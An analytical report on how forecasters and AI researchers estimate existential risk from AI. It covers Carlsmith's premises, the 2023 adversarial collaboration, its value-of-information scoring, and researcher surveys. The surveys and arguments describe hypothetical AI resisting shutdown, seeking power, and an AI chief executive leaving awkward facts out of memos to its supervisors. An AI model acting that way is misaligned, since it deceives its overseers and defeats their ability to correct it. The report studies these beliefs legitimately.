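In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he granted that the worry was real but did not think the solution was to stop splitting the argument into premises. If several things have to go wrong, an argument with fewer premises can hide that fact, and a direct guess can hide it completely.

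His shorter version was partly an attempt to test for the bias. If more steps push the answer down, three premises should give a higher total than six. With three he got 4.6%, slightly less than the original 5.1%. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and put the chance of that at about 95%. Neither result is strong evidence, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent. He thought the exercise did little to remove possible biases.

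Carlsmith and the superforecasters used the same six steps, so the number of steps can't by itself explain why the superforecasters' product was lower. Having that many steps would have to bias them more than him, perhaps because he had spent longer thinking about what each condition implied.

### Overall estimates against products

Good Judgment checked for this mistake by asking the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The group's figures from May 2023 suggest a bias, because the median overall estimate was 1% but the medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%.

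This comparison is weaker than it looks because a different person may supply the median for each premise, so the medians don't multiply the way one person's probabilities do. In September 2022 the discrepancy was reversed, as the medians multiplied to 0.9% while the median overall estimate was about 0.3%.

Comparing each person's overall estimate with the product of their own answers avoids that problem. Seventeen of the 21 superforecasters gave one usable number for every premise and one for the total. For thirteen of them, the total equals the product apart from small differences like those produced by rounding. Such close agreement, sometimes down to millionths of a percent, suggests that they multiplied their answers to get the total. If so, their overall estimates can't be used to check whether multiplying misled them.

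The other four are more informative, though they are a small sample. Three gave an overall estimate higher than the product of their premise probabilities, and one gave a lower estimate. One forecaster's answers multiplied to 0.007%, but the stated total was 5%. Another's multiplied to 0.4%, against a stated 15%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who reviewed the report and later became known for forecasts of rapid AI progress, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. Most of these differences are in the direction that critics of splitting the argument into premises would predict, but they may also reflect misread premises or catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

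Bias from splitting the argument into premises could explain the fivefold difference between the superforecasters' 0.2% and their 1%. But even 1% is only a fifth of Carlsmith's original estimate and less than a tenth of his estimate as of May 2022.

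## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: participants, procedure and changes of mind

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study partly to answer the complaint that the two sides in the tournament had not engaged with each other enough. They kept the group small and provided moderators to encourage deeper discussion.

### Who took part

The skeptics had given low estimates in the tournament and had impressed the organizers or other participants as careful reasoners who were easy to work with. To find concerned participants, the organizers started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of these people had good public records on short-range forecasts, so the skeptics were not the only skilled forecasters.

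The organizers chose the participants for their opposing views, and people chosen because they defend a position well may be slower than most to change their minds.

Some members of the two groups gave similar estimates, though. Three of the eleven concerned participants turned out to be at 10% or below. The lowest of them was at 4%, while the highest skeptic started at 3%, and by the end these two were at 2.4% and 2%. The skeptics' own starting estimates ranged from 3% down to one in a hundred million, excluding one figure that its author later corrected as a typing mistake. That is a three-million-fold range, compared with a 250-fold gap between the two groups' medians.

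The question they disagreed about includes catastrophes in which people misuse AI, as well as those in which machines turn on people. A catastrophe counts as caused by AI if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe it would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. So a virus that terrorists designed with AI's help would count, whereas Carlsmith's premises left out misuse.

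### Eight weeks of argument

The organizers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Part of the difference arose because the organizers gave the skeptics a reading list on AI risk, which included Holden Karnofsky's blog series *Most Important Century*. They also held three one-hour question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency, and most of the skeptics attended. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent skeptical reading for the concerned participants. The study was therefore a better test of whether skeptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would.

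The skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. They met deadlines more often and wrote more emails. The organizers wonder whether personality differences help explain the disagreement.

Most of the argument took place on a private online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. Each was supposed to summarize the other's view before they looked together for cruxes. The organizers' staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

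The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organizers picked about eleven, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked forecasters to spend around ten minutes on each. This produced 33 "flash" questions. Forecasters spent about an hour on another four questions and gave written reasons for their answers. All but one of the 37 questions had a deadline around 2030, and the other was about explosive economic growth by 2070.

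For every question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's public code repository, *adversarial-collab*, contains these answers under the participants' aliases, so anyone can recalculate the results.

### How far the estimates moved

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
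|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio of the concerned group's median to the skeptics' median fell from 250 to about 167. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected the typing mistake. The skeptics' median rose, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

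In a group of eleven, the median is one person's answer. The concerned group's median fell because the person who started at 25% moved to 20%, explaining that relevant people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. If that participant had stayed at 25% and everyone else had moved as they did, the median would not have changed. Likewise, the skeptics' median rose because one person went from 0.10% to 0.12%, partly from a suspicion that AI tools might become too useful for people to restrict. The medians are therefore weak evidence that eight weeks of argument brought the groups closer.

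Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy. One was the person at the median. Another halved an estimate of 60%, partly because a shift in public opinion and a statement about the risk signed by leading figures in AI made a slowdown seem more likely. The third went from 21% to 18% after realizing that the original estimate had ignored regulation, so that change came partly from further thought as well as from the news.

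Of the other three, one had used the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared as a precedent, and found evidence that it was less bleak than it had seemed. Another gave no reason. Only one of the six explicitly credited the project's discussions, and this participant had not become much more hopeful. They lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% because they now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but leaves some people alive, for example to trade them with distant aliens.

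Some skeptics changed their estimates by large factors. One nearly tripled an estimate of 0.4%, citing the danger of a period in which AI systems are gaining control but are not yet clearly superior to people. Another changed an estimate twice, mostly because of a closer reading of the question. This skeptic tripled an estimate of 0.1% after discovering partway through that an economic collapse could count as an existential catastrophe, then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that a collapse deep enough to count would mean the death of at least 85% of humanity.

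A skeptic whose direct estimate started at 0.2% had also answered a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises, and those answers implied a risk about a hundred times lower. The skeptic trusted the lower figure more, admitted to having been "hedging up", and halved the direct estimate. Critics of splitting an argument into steps would say that the direct estimate was the more trustworthy of the two.

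One skeptic began with an estimate of one in a hundred million, but saw perhaps a 50% chance of revising it within seven years, almost certainly upward. This violates conservation of expected evidence, which requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later. The skeptic noticed the problem without help and multiplied the estimate by ten, then multiplied it by ten again "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The exact figure for at least some of the lowest estimates therefore seems to have had little reasoning behind it.

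Another skeptic doubled their estimate only because most of the other estimates were higher. The skeptic who started at 3% first moved up after discussing instrumental convergence, then down to 2% because they expected regulation to restrict open-source work and make the technology stagnate. This reason also concerned policy, so the news of spring 2023 lowered estimates on both sides.

According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, academics who collaborate with their opponents rarely abandon their original theory either, though they often end up with a more nuanced version of it. But those academics can run a study and look at the result, while the 22 forecasters had mainly each other's arguments, many of which they had heard before. Most of the data they agreed to look for would not be available until 2030.

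### Could each side state the other's case?

In a survey at the end of the project, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They grouped the answers under headings and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with the arguments its opponents gave for that view.

The skeptics did well. The concerned participants' arguments for high risk fell under six headings, and five of them reappear in the skeptics' version:

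- base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, are little help with a technology this new
- AI is progressing fast
- instrumental convergence is likely, or at least may be
- aligning AI with human aims is technically hard
- developers have incentives to be careless

One skeptic, under the alias Blake, answered in character and complained of the skeptical team's "smug dismissiveness". The skeptics left out the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. They also attributed to their opponents an argument the opponents seldom made, that a terrible outcome calls for caution even if it is unlikely.

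The concerned participants summarized the skeptical case under four headings: the number of things that must go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of real-world evidence, and people's ability to control dangerous technology. The skeptics' own summary has two more headings, that nobody has shown AI systems will want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon. Either of these beliefs, about AI agency and slow progress, could be a shared premise behind the low estimates. If either is, the concerned participants left out the most important part of the skeptical case.

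The omission is less stark in the individual answers. A concerned participant called Zoe wrote that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to. Another, Xander, mentioned that comparisons with the human brain might understate how hard it is to build AGI. Each participant could name only three arguments, and the researchers wrote the headings.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that each side could summarize the other's arguments well. They made this assessment themselves and describe no scoring rule or outside judge. They did not ask participants during the project whether their opponents understood them, but they did ask for a general opinion of the other group. Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics,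 and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some people on both sides said the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong.

Naming an argument is also fairly easy after eight weeks of hearing it. It is harder to understand how someone gets from their arguments to their risk estimate, as the transcript of a call between Blake and a concerned participant called Wesley shows. Blake didn't rule out AI far more capable than people this century, thought today's safeguards looked inadequate, and didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley could not understand how someone with those views could put the risk at one in a thousand.

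The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for the countless outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be a fair description. Wesley then asked why people should end up fine in 99% of those outcomes, but the call ended without an answer. Blake said that finding a question that would really change the forecast was "a little like pinning jello to the wall".

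Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding and lack of engagement as explanations for the disagreement "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the study makes it hard to believe that the skeptics gave low estimates only because they had never heard the case for concern, but gives less reason to think that the concerned participants understood why the skeptics' estimates were low.

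### Scoring the questions

The organizers ranked 37 candidate cruxes by value of information (VOI). A crux's VOI is how much a person can expect learning its answer to reduce their uncertainty about the ultimate question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. VOI is zero if the person already knows the answer, or if their estimate would be the same whatever the answer turned out to be.

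Call the ultimate question U and the crux C. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p),

with logarithms to base 10. Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. The value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the person learns the answer:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C)).

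Here P(U|C) is the person's estimate of catastrophe if the event in question happens, and P(U|not C) is the estimate if it doesn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues instead derive the same quantity from the log score, which rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They ask how much a person can expect their score to improve once they know the answer. This expected improvement always equals the expected drop in entropy.

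Their example is an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Her entropy now is H(0.20) ≈ 0.2173. Her expected entropy afterwards is

0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 ≈ 0.2128.

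The difference is about 0.0045. The most any question could be worth to Alice is 0.2173, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Her question is therefore worth about 2% of the maximum, which is similar to the median for some of the concerned group's highest-ranked questions.

People with low estimates have much less uncertainty to reduce. Consider a skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives some event a 1% chance, and would raise that risk estimate to 1% if the event happened. The same formula gives the question a VOI of only 0.00006, about a seventieth of Alice's. As a share of the skeptic's own maximum, that is 1.8%, almost the same as Alice's. Comparing raw VOI across the two camps would make nearly every question look useless to skeptics, so percent of maximum is the fairer comparison.

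Both figures use the person's own probabilities. If someone is wrongly certain that an event won't happen, the event will score as uninformative for them. To allow for this, Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each camp would expect the *other* to learn. For the skeptics, this calculation keeps their own conditional estimates but uses the concerned participants' probability of the event. If a question ranks much higher on this version, the camps can bet on whether the skeptics will be more surprised than they expect.

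A question can be informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures whether an answer would bring them closer. It needs a measure of disagreement, and the study adds together two quantities: what Alice's log score would be expected to gain from adopting Bob's estimate if Bob is right, and what Bob's would gain from adopting Alice's if she is right. If their estimates are a and b, the sum simplifies to

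D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(b ÷ (1 − b))).

VOD is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after the crux resolves:

VOD = D now − P × D if C happens − (1 − P) × D if it doesn't.

A positive result means the two people should expect to disagree less, and the study calls such a question a convergent crux. A negative result means they should expect to disagree more, and the study calls the question a divergent crux.

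Alice and Bob may disagree about how likely C is, so the formula uses a compromise value for P. The study converts their two probabilities to odds and takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together.

In the report's second example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive, and Bob gives it a 1% chance. Both would say 60% if it did arrive. If it didn't, Alice would still say 60% and Bob would say 0.4%. Their disagreement now is

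0.59 × 2.17 ≈ 1.28.

It would vanish if AGI arrived and grow to about 1.53 if it didn't. Alice's odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the compromise probability is 50%, and

VOD ≈ 1.28 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1.53 ≈ 0.52.

By this measure, AGI is an excellent convergent crux for the pair. But neither of them believes the 50%. If Bob used his own 1%, he would get a VOD of about −0.23, meaning he would expect their disagreement to grow. VOD is best read as how much an outsider who trusts both people equally would expect their disagreement to shrink.

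Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant and reported the value for the median pair. By this measure, one of the best questions with a 2030 deadline was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two.

### Weak points in the numbers

Many of the medians are based on fewer than eleven people. At most eight concerned participants gave usable answers to any of the ten-minute questions, and only five did for several of them. To see how much the rankings depended on chance, the researchers drew many new groups of eleven at random from the actual participants, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again. The concerned group's top question ranked above almost every other question in every sample. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in only about 75% of the samples, and much of the ranking below it was noise.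 This check measures only chance variation among people like those who took part, and can't correct for how the organizers chose them.

The conditional forecasts were sometimes unstable, and their accuracy is unproven. Forecasters were asked twice whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, and they spent about ten minutes on the question the first time and about an hour the second. The concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe given those disasters was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. The second figure is below the group's starting median, so disasters that had first seemed a warning sign now seemed mildly reassuring. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

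Participants also never gave their estimate for the case in which an event does *not* happen. The researchers worked it out from the other three numbers:

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) ÷ (1 − P(C)).

This is correct for anyone whose probabilities are coherent, but it means that a careless answer distorts two estimates. If Alice had said 38% instead of 28%, her implied estimate for the other case, which nobody asked her for, would have dropped from 15.7% to 10.3%. Her question would then have been worth 10% of the maximum instead of 2%. An error of ten percentage points, which is easy to make in ten minutes, can make a question look five times as informative.

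The formula produces a negative probability when someone claims a bigger change than their starting estimate allows. The researchers asked these people to revise their answers and dropped the six sets, out of 647, that stayed incoherent. They dropped seven more because the implied estimate was exactly 0% or 100%. Four of these thirteen sets came from the question that ranked highest for the skeptics, which was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI by 2030. Only seven skeptics have usable answers to that question. The check catches only impossible answers, so inaccurate but coherent answers stay in the data.

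Even accurate conditional forecasts do not show what participants think would *cause* more or less danger. The instructions did not say whether to imagine the event alone or everything it would reveal about the world, and most people seem to have done the latter. Someone whose estimate would rise if the United States passed strict AI laws may think the laws would help but expect governments to pass them only after something alarming has happened.

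Participants may also have imagined different events when answering the same question. When asked what they would conclude if an AI resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic might picture a minor laboratory result that only technically meets the definition. Their answers would then differ even if they would react the same way to any actual case.

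## What surveys and interviews show about skeptical AI researchers

Most of the skeptics in the forecasting studies are generalists. People who build AI systems might be skeptical for different reasons, or have better grounds for the same reasons. It is hard to tell which, because studies of AI researchers have mostly collected either probabilities of disaster or opinions about the arguments, and have rarely connected the two. They also don't single out people who put the risk below 1%. In this section, a "skeptical" researcher is someone who rejects part of the case for concern or calls the risks overstated, which is a much looser standard.

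### Interviews with 97 researchers

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains conversations from February and March 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked to 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted people who were already worried. But Gates recalls that the response rate was usually under 5%, and thinks the sample leaned towards friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money.

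Gates asked whether people will eventually build AI general enough to replace all human jobs. Gates then presented the alignment argument, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Finally, Gates presented a version of instrumental convergence, that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down, and gave the example of an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and so leaves awkward facts out of the memo its supervisors read.

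| Claim | Accepted at some point | Never accepted | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI will eventually exist | 73 | 21 | 3 |
| Alignment argument | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| Shutdown argument | 55 | 36 | 6 |

These counts overstate support for the case for concern, because anyone who accepted a claim at any point in the conversation counts as accepting it. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 95 who answered must have both accepted and rejected it. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody systematically checked the sorting.

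Accepting that general AI will exist also didn't mean expecting it soon. Of the 73 who accepted it, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said longer, and 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

People who thought general AI would never arrive mostly said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. The most common objection to the alignment argument was that developers would solve such problems as a normal part of their work, though this category included varied remarks. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, or expected testing to catch bad systems before release. Some said that designers wouldn't choose an objective that caused the problem, or that alignment needn't be perfect. People mostly answered the shutdown argument by saying that designers would avoid creating the incentive, or that humans and other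 AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people thought misuse was the bigger problem.

Much of this resembles what the forecasters said about slow progress and people's ability to keep control. The researchers put more faith in good design, which is unsurprising given that they write objective functions at work. Their common objections don't include the difficulty of killing everyone, which was a popular argument in the tournament. But Gates asked whether such systems would be dangerous, and an interviewee could answer that without considering whether the systems could kill everyone.

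People's views on the different claims were only weakly related, which suggests that no single belief lay behind all this skepticism. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, expecting general AI correlated at 0.28 with accepting the alignment argument and at 0.27 with accepting the shutdown argument. People who thought general AI would never come were more likely to reject the arguments, but most people who rejected at least one argument still expected general AI to arrive eventually. People who expected general AI within 50 years and people who expected it after more than 200 were both more likely to accept the alignment argument than those in between, so acceptance did not rise steadily as expected dates got nearer.

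Acceptance of the alignment argument was only loosely related to acceptance of the shutdown argument. The correlation did not reach p < 0.1, a lenient threshold, which with about 90 people means it was smaller than about 0.18. Sorting answers roughly would weaken any real correlation, so this is modest evidence against a single shared premise about AI agency. But a researcher who doubts that AI systems will resist shutdown may still doubt that designers will get exactly what they want.

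### Field's questionnaire

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, based a survey on Gates's interviews. He used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of them, then reworded the top nine as statements for people to rate on a five-point agreement scale. The survey therefore measures how common the interviewees' opinions are in another sample, but it isn't an independent source of reasons.

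Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

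For seven of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average score in each occupation, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Agree | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
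| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

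Among these people, 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Several of the 2023 skeptics similarly doubted the risk but thought it deserved attention.

The occupational averages are uncertain because the groups are so small. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. The safety researchers differed least from the academics on whether AIs will develop drives of their own, with gaps of 0.36 points on self-preservation and 0.52 on tools. The gaps were 1.32 points on whether AGI is too far away and 1.64 on whether people can always turn AIs off. A typical academic in this sample half expected AIs to try to preserve themselves, but was much more confident than the safety researchers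 that people could turn them off.

### Tools and agents

Field's main conclusion is that experts hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They think advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. If that were right, a belief about AI agency would be a strong candidate for the shared premise behind low estimates.

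The evidence for the two worldviews is a diagram of correlations between survey answers. Field selected the statements with the strongest correlations and drew a line between any two whose answers had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Choosing the strongest correlations after seeing the data also tends to exaggerate them.

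This method groups statements, not people, and Field does not report how many respondents held each worldview. The same diagram could come from a population in which most people fall somewhere between trust and alarm and hardly anyone is at either end.

The wording could also have produced some of the pattern. Agreeing with any of the three "tool" statements expresses less worry, and agreeing with either "agent" statement expresses more. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement would score high on all five, and enough of them would create positive correlations within each group.

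Even if the worldviews are real, the survey can't show that a belief about agency causes a low estimate. Despite the paper's title, Field reports no respondent's probability of doom, and his "timelines" record when people *want* AGI, not when they expect it. The nearest thing to a risk estimate is the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field treats that statement as part of the tool worldview, so the worldview can't also explain it.

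The direction of causation is also unclear. Some respondents may have concluded that the risk is overstated because they think AI will remain a tool. Others may find talk of extinction silly and so agree with any statement that makes AI sound harmless. Working in industry might also encourage both opinions. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to change some people's minds about whether AI will remain a tool and see whether their risk estimates changed too.

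### Larger surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Answers varied widely, so one can ask what might explain the low ones.

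Doubts about whether human-level AI will ever exist can't fully explain the low estimates. One question told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. About 42% still gave less than a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction. They could still have doubted that AI would go far beyond human level. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence exists, but a 60% chance after thirty years.

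Limiting the question to the next 100 years seems to make little difference to researchers' estimates. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the chance that AI advances ever cause human extinction or disempowerment, and another for the chance that this happens within 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups, and the mean was 16.2% in the first and 14.4% in the second. If many researchers thought, as the skeptic called James did, that the danger is more than a century away, the second group should have given much lower estimates.

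There are reasons not to rely on small differences like these. Another group estimated the chance of a narrower event, the same outcome caused by human *inability to control* AI, yet gave a higher median of 10%. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Many may have answered 5% to mean "unlikely, but not absurd", whatever the deadline.

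Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance. By contrast, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would talk like a human expert on most topics. So researchers, like some of the forecasters, find very capable AI more plausible than power-seeking AI. It would be useful to check whether respondents who doubted that AI would seek power also gave lower estimates of extinction.

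No survey of researchers from 2025 or 2026 appears to report that correlation, or one between expected timelines and estimates of existential risk. Field's is the only recent survey that relates beliefs about agency to any opinion about risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about their attitudes and worries. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the survey "suggests not". But researchers can rank other problems higher and still give a substantial estimate of existential risk. In the 2023 survey, 86% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while the median respondent gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 5%.

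A smaller study points to beliefs about long-run growth as a possible reason for low estimates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from assisting developers to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that growth would become explosive. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament also disagreed about economic growth. Because the study covered only 25 hand-picked people, its findings are worth following up but can't establish what drives anyone's estimate.

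### Have the skeptics heard the arguments?

Field prefers the simpler explanation that many researchers are skeptical because they don't know the safety literature. In his survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was bigger for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of people familiar with that term thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

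*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as showing that the experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their exposure to safety ideas. Field describes the relationship as strong, but the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of the negative correlation between knowing what instrumental convergence is and calling the risks overstated. Based on Field's averages, being a safety researcher correlates at about −0.4 with calling the risks overstated. Suppose it also correlates at 0.5 with knowing the term, which seems reasonable for people recruited through a safety fellowship. Multiplying the two gives −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's view. People who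 join such a fellowship were also probably worried before they learned the term.

Conversely, a skeptic could argue that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work, since Field's most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields. Many researchers seem to believe something like this. In the 2023 survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, though they may have been thinking mainly of the general public.

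Field did run a test that could separate cause from correlation, randomly assigning each person one of four short readings and asking for their opinions before and after. The readings were an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general; and a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

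He takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, which fits poorly with his claim that the skeptics mainly lack information. The result is weak evidence for either view. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so each passage had perhaps 22 readers, who spent less than five minutes on it. A few pages might also be too little to make anyone familiar with a literature.

Gates's interviews gave people more time with the arguments. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment. That works out at about 53% acceptance among people new to the term and about 64% among the others. Some researchers evidently do lack only an introduction. But the small difference also suggests that, once people have heard the argument, their previous familiarity doesn't matter much. Acceptance of both arguments together was more closely related to the ranking of a person's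 university, with a correlation of 0.37, and nobody would conclude from this that prestige makes people worry about AI. (The analysts looked at a great many correlations, so a few of that size could be luck.)

Nine of the 30 interviewees who said at some point that general AI would never happen went on to give a date for it. Five or six months after the interviews, 42 of the 82 people who replied to a follow-up email said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. They weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved. About 60% of those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had.

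Grace and colleagues offer some support for Field's explanation, noting that participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. Here too, the causation may run the other way, since worried people have more reason to think about the risk. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the indifference among researchers who have never considered the question. It is a poor explanation for the views of the 40 interviewees who heard the alignment argument in conversation and never accepted it, and a worse one for those of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, who could state most of their opponents' case.

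## What happened as short-term evidence came in

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers with the forecasts. Both superforecasters and experts had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### The tournament's resolved questions

Three of the questions were about AI scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

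The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The ratios are this report's own calculations.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
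| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Someone who was undecided in 2022 about whether the experts or the superforecasters understood AI progress better should now favor the experts. The four results aren't independent, because general progress in AI raised all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds in the experts' favor are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that would be correct only if the results were independent.

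Even 65 to 1 odds would be about AI progress, and would be little evidence about the risk of extinction. The most and least worried participants had made nearly the same short-run forecasts, so fast progress surprised both groups, and neither can claim the results show it was right about the risk.

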